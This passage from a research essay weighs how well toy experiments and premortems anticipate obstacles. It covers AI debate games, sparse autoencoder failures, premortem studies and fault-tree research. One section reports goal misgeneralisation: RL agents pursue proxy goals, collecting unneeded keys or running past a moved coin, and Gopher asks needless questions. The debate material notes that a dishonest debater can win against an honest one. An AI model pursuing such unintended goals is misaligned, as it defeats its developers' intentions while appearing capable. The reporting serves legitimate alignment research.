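|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues emphasised the result in the last column, but it overstates the gain from debate in one respect. Without debate, the judge had to choose among ten digits, while in this version of the debate it chose only between the two that the players had named. On the other hand, the liar was credited with the best of the nine possible lies, which makes the gain look smaller. The middle column is closer to a like-for-like comparison, because the judge still considered all ten digits and any wrong answer counted as a win for the liar. In that column, debate raised accuracy by 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six.

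Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with a photograph of a cat or a dog. The debaters can say anything they like to the judge, who can't see the photograph, but each may reveal only one pixel. For example, Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. In informal play, Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie", at least when the players knew the game. They left a formal experiment for later.

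Neither game could produce an obfuscated argument. The debaters could see the whole picture and check any claim about it, which the honest side in an obfuscated argument can't do. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters more capable than the judge, but good enough systems didn't exist, so they gave the debaters extra information instead, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The digit game also excluded poor play, because a search program with full access to the judge simulated 10,000 continuations before choosing each pixel.

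A toy model that includes the missing ingredient can be played with cards. Suppose Alice can see 1,024 cards and Bob knows only how many are red. Alice claims there is one more red card than there is, then says how many red cards are in each half of the pack. Bob knows she is lying but has to guess which half's count is false. Alice splits the half he picks and gives a count for each part, and they repeat this until, after ten rounds, one card is left and the judge turns it over. Bob wins only if he guessed right every time, which happens on average once in 1,024 games. If he could see the cards, he would always win. In a real obfuscated argument, Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, but playing this game for an afternoon would have shown how much debate depends on the honest player being able to check claims.

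The digit trial did give one useful warning, because the liar did far better when it could change its story in response to the pixels already shown. A similar problem came up in the later debates between people, and the team introduced cross-examination to deal with it.

### Sparse autoencoders and known features

Researchers can build data from features they choose and test whether an SAE finds them. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* described an early trial of this kind in December 2022. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, an AI safety company, used random directions as the features, twice as many as the data had dimensions. They made each data point by adding up a few of these directions at random strengths. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

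The researchers were slightly surprised that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered nearly all the true directions. The L1 penalty could vary by almost a factor of ten without being too weak or too strong, and giving the SAE several times as many units as there were features did little harm. This was good evidence that the method could work, and within a year two teams had used it to find interpretable features in language models. But the trial gave little sign of the faults that researchers found later.

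Shrinkage was almost certainly present, since the SAEs had an L1 penalty. But the researchers judged success by comparing directions, which shrinkage leaves unchanged. About a year later, Sharkey mentioned the effect in a comment on the post. A reader who had thought the penalty was exactly right then worked through an example with a single number and changed their mind.

Feature absorption was harder to find in this data because it occurs most clearly when one feature always implies another. The researchers used random correlations and say they didn't explore different levels of correlation. They also averaged their measure over all features. If five directions out of 500 were 45 degrees off and the rest were perfect, the average similarity would fall only from 1 to 0.997.

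They did foresee that an SAE with too few units would learn combinations of features, probably correlated ones, or only the most common features. Their remedy was to make the SAE large enough, which is easy when the experimenter knows how many features there are.

The results for a small language model differed from those for the toy data. SAEs of different sizes learned quite different features, so the team couldn't tell whether any had found the true features. Sharkey later suspected that they hadn't trained these SAEs for long enough. In a follow-up with an even smaller language model, the results were closer to those for the toy data.

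### Two repairs that worked only in the toy

Chanin and colleagues first noticed absorption in SAEs for real language models, and later reproduced it in a toy model, described in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*. The toy model has four perpendicular features and an SAE with four units. When the features occur independently, the SAE recovers all of them perfectly. Absorption appeared after the researchers made a single change, which was to let feature 1 occur only together with feature 0.

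The experiment could have been run in 2022, since it needs only an ordinary SAE and four made-up features. Absorption also occurred when the implication was imperfect. When feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases, a weak penalty produced only slight absorption, but a stronger one restored the full effect.

In the toy model, absorption seemed to require an encoder and a decoder that use different directions, so the researchers forced the two to share the same weights. This eliminated absorption in the toy model, even when the model had to represent ten features in nine dimensions. But when they trained SAEs with shared weights on Gemma 2 2B, they still found similar faults.

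*Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, explains why the toy model gave a misleading result. Its SAE had as many units as features, whereas an SAE for a language model almost certainly has fewer units than features. The researchers built a new toy model with 20 features and an SAE with only five units. When the features were independent, the SAE learned the five that contributed most to the error. When two of these were always accompanied by another feature, the SAE learned mixtures of features, even with shared weights.

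The researchers found a fix for this too. In the new toy model, a unit fired strongly for the feature it mainly represented and weakly for a feature that had leaked into it, so they penalised weak activations. The units then matched true features again, although in one test the SAE stopped representing the most valuable feature. The researchers struggled to make the method work on real language models. They suspected that strong and weak activations overlap in those models, so no threshold can separate them.

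They also tested whether an SAE with a single unit would learn a general feature cleanly, because Matryoshka SAEs depend on very small SAEs doing so. The unit learned a blend of the general feature and the two specific ones that implied it, so they warned that Matryoshka SAEs wouldn't completely solve absorption.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named the problem "hedging" and showed that an SAE merges correlated features if it has fewer units than there are features. The effect gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. Unlike absorption, which comes from the demand for sparsity, hedging comes from the demand for accurate reconstruction, so a better sparsity penalty won't remove it. They found it in toy models and in SAEs trained on language models. Two and a half years earlier, Conjecture's team had written roughly the same thing about SAEs with too few units.

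### A larger toy

By 2026, researchers were building synthetic data sets such as *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which puts 16,384 features into 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can occur only if a more general one does. The data also include weaker correlations between features, and some features are much more common than others. The recommended sparse autoencoder has 4,096 units, deliberately fewer than the number of features, and takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one processor.

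Each SAE unit got an F1 score for how well it detected the feature it matched best. F1 combines how often the unit is right when it fires with how often it fires when it should, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which reached about 0.88. Logistic regression trained on labelled examples averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

This resembles the result that most damaged the case for SAEs in 2025, when they performed worse than linear probes on language models. Someone could have obtained the synthetic-data result in 2023, before DeepMind or anyone else had invested in large collections of SAEs. But I doubt anyone would have believed it. A sceptic could have called the made-up hierarchies unrealistic, and there would have been no language model results to counter that objection.

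Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested SAEs that choose their units one at a time, subtracting each unit's contribution before choosing the next. This avoids the weakness of a one-pass encoder, and these SAEs reconstructed the data best, but they matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the true features more tightly, the SAEs reconstructed the data better but learned worse features, because they exploited the accidental overlap between directions. Bricken and colleagues had suspected in 2023 that a repeated search might be "too strong", and these results on synthetic data support that suspicion.

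The results show that SAEs can fail even if every feature is a direction. Some defenders had blamed the failures on language models, whose features may not be simple directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in the SAEs themselves. That goes a little too far, because SAEs could have their own faults and also rest on a false assumption about language models.

Korznikov and colleagues used an easier test, with features that occur independently, and three of the four kinds of SAE they tried still failed it. In an earlier toy model with only four independent features, an SAE had recovered them perfectly. So correlation can't be all that the smallest toy models lacked, and their small size may have been misleading too.

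### A failure that theory predicted

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, one that coincided with the intended goal during training. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described this kind of failure in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which contained no experiments. Later that year, Matthew Barnett proposed a game to test the idea. An agent earns points by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Keys are scarce during training, so picking up every key helps the agent score. Barnett expected the agent to keep collecting keys when they became plentiful, even if it had no use for them.

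Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch, Sharkey and colleagues built this game and several others for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The agents did collect keys they didn't need. In another game, the agent had to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

These trials included the condition that can produce the failure because their designers took it directly from the theory. If the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that seeks the coin and one that heads for the end earn the same reward in every training level, so training doesn't favor either one. Games like these show that the failure can happen, but not how often it will, because the designers removed all the evidence that could have taught the agent the difference. When they placed the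 coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent made the mistake much less often.

The theory of 2019 was also mainly about systems that search internally for ways to achieve a goal. An agent that runs to the right may be following a habit rather than searching, so the games confirm the predicted behaviour but not its predicted cause. The behaviour also appeared in at least one large language model, Gopher. In a 2022 paper, Rohin Shah and colleagues gave Gopher example conversations in which it asked for the values of unknown variables before working out a sum. When a sum had no unknown variables, Gopher still asked a needless question.

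### When a small trial is a good guide

For a small trial to reveal an obstacle, it has to contain the cause, and somebody has to measure the damage.

| Trial | Cause of the later trouble | In the trial? | Did anyone measure the damage? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy superposition model, 2022 | Sparse features and a ReLU | Yes | Yes | Confirmed a known suspicion |
| Pixel debates, 2018 | Claims that an honest debater can't check | No | No | False reassurance |
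| SAEs on synthetic data, 2022 | The L1 penalty | Yes | No | Missed shrinkage |
| SAEs with shared weights, 2024 | Fewer units than features | No | No | False reassurance |
| Games with keys and coins, 2022 | Goals that training can't tell apart | Yes | Yes | Confirmed a prediction |

A toy model can raise a false alarm when it contains something the real system lacks. In one test in *Broken Latents*, an SAE had eight units for four independent features and used a spare unit for a combination of two features. An SAE for a large language model is unlikely to have spare units, so if the fault depends on them, it shouldn't matter there.

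The experimenter's idea of the right answer can also cause a false alarm. Suppose every input combines one of two shapes with one of two colours, always at equal strength, and an SAE learns a unit for each of the four combinations. An experimenter who expected a unit for each shape and each colour might conclude that the SAE had failed, even though shapes and colours never occur separately in this data and so nothing in it shows that they, rather than the combinations, are the true features.

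Failures in toy models should carry over to real models more reliably than successes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their data a lower-bound test, since an SAE that fails when all its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a language model. An SAE that succeeds has only been shown to work under easy conditions. This argument holds only if the toy is easier than the real task, which isn't always so. The toy with ten features in nine dimensions had more overlap between features than its designers expected in a real model. Small networks can also fail at things that larger ones learn easily, so a failure in a small game may disappear with scale.

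*SynthSAEBench* is the most direct recent test of whether findings on small, artificial data carry over. Its results match five earlier observations on language models, including that SAEs perform poorly against probes and that Matryoshka SAEs perform well. This supports the rule, because the data contains correlated features and hierarchies, the SAEs are too narrow, and the researchers measured how well units detect features. But the researchers knew all five observations when they designed the data. They also say they don't know how many features a real model has or how strongly these are correlated, so other settings might have matched less well.

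Predictions made in advance from toy models have a worse record. Both fixes tested in the toy models of feature absorption worked on synthetic data but gave disappointing results on real models. In 2022, Conjecture's team had three methods for choosing the size and sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which worked on synthetic data but gave no clear answer for the language model. The prediction in the keys and coins experiments held up better, but it was a prediction that something would go wrong.

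Synthetic data may be more useful for checking measurements than for choosing between methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs on the data from *SynthSAEBench* and tests whether the scores researchers use for language models rise and fall with the SAE's true quality. Nobody can test this on a language model, because the true quality is unknown. A similar test in 2022 could have exposed shrinkage if it had covered the strength of activations as well as their direction.

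It is hard to know which properties of the real system a toy model should include before they have caused trouble. One way to find out is to list how the toy differs from the real system and then change one difference at a time. Conjecture's team wrote such a list in 2022, when their language model gave different results from their synthetic data. Its seven entries included SAEs that were too small, insufficient training, background noise and unexplored levels of correlation between features. Correlation and SAE size both later proved to be serious problems. Testing each entry would have taken a few more runs of a program the team had already written.

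## Experiments on premortems

A toy model can reveal an obstacle only if somebody builds the cause into it. A premortem needs only people who know the plan and an hour or two of their time. Experimenters have tested whether premortems help people think of more reasons for failure, make them less confident or improve results. Only one of the experiments described here compared the reasons people gave with what had gone wrong in a real project.

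### The procedure

In Klein's procedure, the leader announces that the project has failed, and everyone writes down reasons alone and then reads them out in turn. Teams at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, adopted the method soon after his 2007 article and added to it. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, published by an association of US Department of Energy contractors (EFCOG), describes their additions. The teams may invite "wild card" guests from outside the project. Their facilitators add lawsuits, dismissals and colleagues who avoid each other's eyes in the street to the imagined failure. The silent writing can last up to 20 minutes, compared with a few minutes in Klein's version. Afterwards the whole team works out a response to each reason, a task Klein leaves to the manager. Each person can also mark the three risks that worry them most, which gives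 a rough ranking.

*pre mortem*, a short guide to Klein's method, adds that the team should take the list out again every three or four months.

Announcing that a plan has failed gives people permission to criticise it. In a class that Klein taught in 2022, he let the audience read the agenda and asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott (2023), who attended, had noticed oddities in the order of events. The silence turned out to be part of the lesson. Similarly, in one of Klein's own examples, an executive said that a research project had "failed" because the team ran out of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned the review in a 90-minute kickoff meeting, though at least one person in the room knew about it.

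### How more reasons became correct reasons

Klein's article supports the method with a single figure, from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins explains in *The premortem* that people in that study gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, but Klein's article describes the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes".

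The 1989 finding is about how many reasons people list, and adding the word "correctly" makes it a claim about accuracy. Suppose a team lists ten reasons, of which two come true and eight are false alarms. With 30% more reasons, it lists 13. If the extra three are as good as the others, the team will find 2.6 real obstacles on average and raise 10.4 false alarms. If the extra three are all wrong, it will still find two real obstacles but raise 11 false alarms. The 1989 result is consistent with both cases.

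Others have since repeated the 30% figure in Klein's sense rather than the original one. EFCOG, for example, cites his article for the claim that premortems increase the ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

Whether a premortem produces more reasons a plan might fail also depends on the method it is compared with. In two experiments at Michigan Technological University, people did either a premortem or a worst-case exercise. The methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions when 72 people reviewed their own group's plan for an engineering task, but the premortem produced more reasons when 82 people reviewed a complex and unfamiliar plan. In both experiments, people gave different kinds of reasons with each method, so a team might benefit from using both.

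### Less confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, gave 178 university students a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak. Each student evaluated it in one of five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. According to Collins, the premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then thought of solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

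That recovery could mean the students had improved the plan, or only that they felt better once they had an answer to each fear. Confidence ratings can't show which of these happened, or whether the initial fall was justified. If plans of some type succeed 60% of the time, someone whose confidence falls from 80% to 60% has become more accurate, but someone whose confidence falls from 60% to 40% has become less accurate. Nobody carried out the students' plan, so there was no result to compare their ratings with.

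*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, describes a later experiment that used a more familiar situation. An email from the university gave people five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Fifty-three students rated the plan before and after one of three tasks: a premortem, a "promortem" in which they imagined that the plan had succeeded, or an unrelated filler task. The premortem group lost more confidence than the others, a large effect of 0.81 standard deviations, and was the only group that differed from the filler group.

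Keysor and her colleagues also asked 43 students to do a premortem alone or in a group and found no significant difference in confidence between the two conditions. They took this as a sign that working in a group did no harm. But with about 21 students in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed a moderate harm or benefit.

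In the largest study, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) found a side effect of premortems. They ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined doing badly and gave at least two reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or skipped the exercise. Everyone then had a chance to improve their result, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

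*Problems with Premortems* reports that imagining failure reduced people's overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led them to blame more of the failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and they were no more likely than other participants to do anything to improve their result.

Blaming outside causes is sometimes accurate. People who bet on basketball can't control injuries, so a player's injury may explain a lost bet. The lack of action is more worrying for anyone who hopes that a premortem will improve a plan. However, the participants worked alone on their own predictions, whereas in Klein's procedure colleagues hear each other's reasons and a manager is responsible for changing the plan. The study gives a good reason to keep the step in which the team works out responses, but it is weaker evidence about meetings that include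 that step.

### Fewer mistakes in the field

*Premortem light* (2016) describes an experiment that measured how well army cadets carried out their plans. Working in small teams, 48 members of Michigan Tech's officer training programme completed six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a shortened premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, made significantly fewer errors and got stuck on one idea less often, and they took no longer overall.

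This is better evidence of practical value than a confidence rating, and each team served as its own comparison. But with four to six cadets in a team, there would have been only eight to twelve teams. The cadets may also have avoided errors because imagining a failure made them more careful, rather than because they had foreseen those errors.

Each challenge was also short enough to finish in one session. In a research project, several years can pass between the premortem and the obstacle, and the people who attended the meeting may have left.

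### The torpedo experiment

In *How to catch a black swan*, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closest to testing whether premortems find real obstacles. They took their scenario from a past engineering project, so they knew which risks had surprised the people who worked on it. They called these black swans, meaning risks that are hard to predict and potentially catastrophic.

Gallop and colleagues randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. All the teams then had 45 minutes to list the risks of the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which sets off the warhead near the target, to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse, which sets it off on impact.

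Collins describes three kinds of measurement:

- Observers recorded how often people came up with a new risk, added to somebody else's idea, offered a different perspective or criticised an idea.
- Participants rated their team's collaboration and the technique on a six-point scale.
- A panel of senior faculty members scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each proposed change for creativity and usefulness, without knowing which technique the team had used. An item counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both. The panel also identified the risks that matched the real project's black swans.

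The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks, proposed more effective changes, and were better at identifying the black swans. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's thesis on the same comparison, called the premortem superior in three of the hypothesis tests. Neither Collins's account nor the thesis abstract includes effect sizes, so the result supports the claim that premortems work better, but not an estimate of how many more surprises a team should expect to catch.

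The sample was also smaller than the number of participants suggests, because people in the same team share their ideas. The number that matters is the number of teams, which was between 17 and 25. Suppose there were ten teams for each technique and each team either named a black swan or didn't. If two brainstorming teams named one, at least eight premortem teams would have had to do so for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. A significant result from so few teams usually means either that the effect is very large or that chance has exaggerated it.

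Klein's procedure combines an imagined failure with silent writing, and the comparison doesn't show which part helped. Keysor and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which people who brainstormed in groups produced fewer unique ideas than people who brainstormed alone. If the brainstorming teams talked from the start, some of the premortem's advantage may have come from the silent writing. A fairer test would have both groups write alone and ask only one of them to imagine that the project had failed.

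None of the measures that Collins describes counts false alarms. The panel's scores exclude implausible risks, but a plausible risk may never happen, and a team that lists more plausible risks has more chances to name a black swan. The panel also had to decide whether a team's wording matched a real event. Judges who know what happened may read too much into a vague phrase such as "the fuse behaves unexpectedly at sea". The judges didn't know which technique a team had used, so any such leniency should have raised the scores of both techniques and made both look better at foresight than they were.

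### Premortems on real projects

Savannah River's records cover far more risks than any experiment. In 39 premortems over almost eight years, teams listed 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per premortem, in about three hours. EFCOG followed some of the projects to the next stage, when staff review activities such as design, construction and testing one at a time. Of the 425 risks that ended up in these projects' registers, 313 (74%) came from the premortems and the rest from the later reviews.

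The 74% exaggerates the premortem's advantage because the premortem came before the activity reviews and was credited with every risk that both methods would have found. About 19% of the premortem risks were in the two most serious categories, and EFCOG found similar proportions among the risks that the activity reviews added. This implies that the premortems missed roughly 20 serious risks, although EFCOG suggests that the teams may have known more about their projects by the time of the later reviews.

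Nobody checked which of the risks came true, so the records measure only how quickly teams fill a register. A site that has kept such registers for years could check this with little effort.

Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, used premortems on their own new design for a device that libraries would lend to people with little computer experience to connect them with a human tutor by video. In an hour and a half, the team of six listed 30 possible failures and 33 solutions. Fifteen of the solutions were new to everyone on the team. The developers in Klein's laptop story already had the answer, but this result suggests that a premortem can also produce new ideas.

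Most of the failures were still easy to recognise, such as a lost charger, no mobile signal or a librarian who makes the device sound difficult. Bettin and colleagues had no control group and don't report whether the failures later occurred. They warn that the method can't guarantee a complete list and suggest combining it with existing lists of common risks.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017) hold premortems on government strategies in small, trusted groups and deliberately keep no written record, because a leak to the press or Congress could undermine support for the strategy. Miller also led an outside red team for the US military from 2002 to 2007, and reports that the team learned something new from a premortem in each of a couple of dozen reviews. Without a list of what the team learned, nobody can count how many of the warnings were right. Miller and Rosenblum also see a downside to false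 alarms, since some participants may use the exercise to water down a plan, and a plan with very little risk may offer little benefit.

### Premortems by language models

Since 2025, researchers have asked language models to imagine failure before acting. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models list the harms an answer could cause, work out their consequences and then write the answer with those harms in mind. They tested this on 2,652 harmful requests in finance, law and medicine, and had other language models rate the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5.

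| Instruction to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 3.38 |
| Reason step by step first | 3.50 |
| Answer safely | 2.64 |
| List harms first | 2.17 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning didn't help this model, so the improvement came from thinking about harm and not just from thinking longer. But the experiment doesn't test foresight, because nobody checked whether the listed harms would have occurred. When Kim and colleagues later trained models with this method, they rewarded only the safety of the final answer, so a model could earn the full reward even if its list of harms was poor.

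*SIMMER* (2026) measured failures in plans that GPT-5.4 wrote for 100 tasks, with and without a prompt telling it to run through structured checks for possible failures before writing. The prompt reduced failures by 1.48 per plan (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.97). Irreversible failures fell from 0.55 to about 0.37 per plan, but the interval for that reduction, 0.02 to 0.35, only just excluded zero. This is stronger evidence than a fall in confidence. However, the researchers chose the checks, so they already knew what kinds of failure to look for.

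Other systems learn from experience which kinds of failure to look for. In *PreFlect* (2026), a model criticises its plan using error patterns that researchers extracted from its earlier runs on different tasks. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) trains a model to predict, before a task, the feedback that a version of the same model would give after seeing the result.

In such training, the forecasts can include hindsight. If somebody writes a warning for step 3 after reading about the failure at step 9, the warning may contain facts that nobody could have known at step 3. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) lets the model that writes its training examples use the full record to understand the error, but requires a forecast that could have been made at the earlier step. If the trouble appears only later, the model must write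 a conditional warning, for example that moving a substance will fail if it isn't yet in a container. People who judge old research plans could use the same rule.

All of these methods work best when failures recur. An agent that has spilled a substance ten times can learn to look for a container, but no group had a set of failed debate protocols to learn from about obfuscated arguments. Trials of AI help for teams are also lacking. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) reviewed eight studies of tools that help people list the effects of an AI system, and found that all the tools supported individuals and neglected how teams work together. None of the impact assessment tools had been compared with unaided people in team brainstorming.

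### Which benefits have evidence

| Outcome | Main evidence | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reasons | Mitchell and colleagues; Michigan Tech | About 30% more in 1989, mixed against a worst-case exercise | Whether the extra reasons are any good |
| Less confidence | Veinott, Keysor, Gandhi and their colleagues | Confidence fell in each group of studies | Whether people became more accurate |
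| Better work | Army cadets; *SIMMER* | Fewer errors | Long projects and unfamiliar kinds of failure |
| Reasons that prove right | Gallop and colleagues | More real surprises than brainstorming | Effect size, false alarms and a second scenario |

Klein's claim about "correctly" identified reasons thus has some support, but from an experiment nine years after his article, not from the study he cited. The evidence that premortems reduce confidence is much stronger. Lower confidence may help a research group if it leads to a small early test, but the group would still have to work out which test to run.

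None of the experiments measured whether a premortem helps people estimate the size of an obstacle. The nearest evidence is on a related technique, tested in four experiments in *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016). People who planned a task by starting from the finished result and working back to the present predicted longer completion times. These predictions are probably more realistic, since people often underestimate how long a task will take, but people can only plan this way if they know what the steps are.

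### From torpedoes to research plans

The torpedo project surprised the people who worked on it, but engineers understood its parts. The participants knew about fuses, sensors and military testing, so they could find a new risk by combining familiar facts. Superposition was similar by 2016, because papers had already described neurons with several meanings and word vectors that were sums of senses. A premortem on a plan to inspect neurons might have found the connection if the team had included someone from neuroscience or signal processing, as Savannah River's teams include a guest. A team that had only worked on image networks would have been less likely to find it.

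Obfuscated arguments are a harder case because nobody had yet published a description of one. People in a premortem can still describe a failure without knowing its cause. In 2018, someone on the debate team could have written that "the honest debater was right and lost anyway". Naming that symptom might have prompted an earlier trial with human debaters. But the team would still have had to work out how a dishonest debater could cause this, and the premortem has no step for that. A builder-breaker exercise does, because the breaker has to construct the failure case in detail.

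For sparse autoencoders, naming a symptom would have been enough, because the worry that they might not prove useful suggests comparing them with linear probes. So a premortem probably helps most when there is an obvious way to test for the imagined failure, even if nobody can explain it yet.

Gallop's design could test premortems on research plans. Experimenters would need old plans with known obstacles, and participants who know the field but not what happened next. Such participants would be hard to find in a field as small as alignment. Half the teams would do a premortem and half an ordinary critique, and judges would count the real obstacles each team found and its false alarms. If 30% of teams found the main obstacle with an ordinary critique and 50% with a premortem, the experiment would need about 93 teams for each method to detect the difference reliably, around nine times as many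 as in the torpedo experiment.

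## Experiments on incomplete lists of causes and steps

Premortems and critics who name obstacles both add to a list of reasons a plan might fail. A research timeline lists steps and how long each will take, so a missing step is counted as taking no time. Psychologists have tested whether people notice when causes are missing from a list, and whether listing more steps improves an estimate.

### A fault tree with missing branches

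A fault tree is a diagram that splits a failure into the ways it could happen, and each of those into more specific causes. Engineers use fault trees for hazards they have little experience of, such as accidents at nuclear plants. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some of them saw a tree with three of the six branches removed. The instructions warned all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

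A student who noticed the gap would have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The same three researchers give the results in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980):

| Who, and which branches were missing | "All other" in the full tree | "All other" in the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
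| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the missing branches had accounted for 39 failures in 100, and students moved only about six of these to "all other problems". They gave the rest to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. A second study found the same effect, and also that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all.

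The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. Still, expertise seems to help somewhat. Mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. There were only 29 mechanics in the two groups, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by pruning, though they still didn't adjust fully.

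The last column of the table comes from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, not from garage records. The experiment shows the two groups' answers are inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth. The full tree may also have had gaps, in which case even its 7.8% for "all other problems" was too low.

Gaps like these have caused real accidents. The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Both causes are easy to understand once someone has listed them.

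### Why unlisted causes get too little weight

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to distinguish three possible explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may think of them but count them under a remaining branch, for instance by treating a corroded cable as a battery problem. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The third is a particular danger when a research plan comes from a well-known group, because readers may assume that the group listed every serious step.

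Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that *A* is true rather than *B* is

*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

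Splitting a description into named parts usually raises its support, even though the event is the same. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident". A fault tree with missing branches does the reverse by combining several named causes under "all other problems".

*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half had a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions, and they gave these three diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. If the first two diagnoses have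 a combined support of 1 in both lists, the support for everything else rose from 1 to about 2.2, because 2.2/3.2 is about 69%.

Naming a possibility can also make it seem too likely. Fifty-two expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man with a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for longer. The four chances should have totaled 100%, but the average answers totaled 164%. A reviewer who considers one obstacle in isolation may overrate it in the same way, while the plan's author underrates everything the plan leaves out. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities described at a similar level of detail, instead of comparing one specific possibility with an unspecified remainder.

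A longer list can also affect decisions. Medical students read a description of a woman with a fever and headache, then a note that many diagnoses were possible. When the note mentioned only sinusitis, 20% wanted a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

### Adding steps to a time estimate

People often underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks took longer. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, and Wiese and colleagues note that studies have found it in personal, academic and work-related tasks. One possible cause, discussed in Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, is that people have an incomplete idea of the steps involved.

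In 2004 Kruger and Evans tested a remedy based on support theory. They asked some people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping, and asked others to list everyone they planned to buy for before answering. The people who made a list gave longer estimates. Kruger and Evans called this "unpacking" the task, and it also lengthened estimates for formatting a document. Unpacking consistently reduced underestimation, but it usually didn't make people better at telling which projects would take longest.

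Later work found that the effect depends on which steps the list contains. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas adapted two of Kruger and Evans's tasks in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, but chose the steps for participants instead of asking them to list their own.

| Imagined task | Step mentioned in the question | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting a dictionary entry | None | 8.5 minutes |
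| | Adding italics and bold type (quick) | 6.2 minutes |
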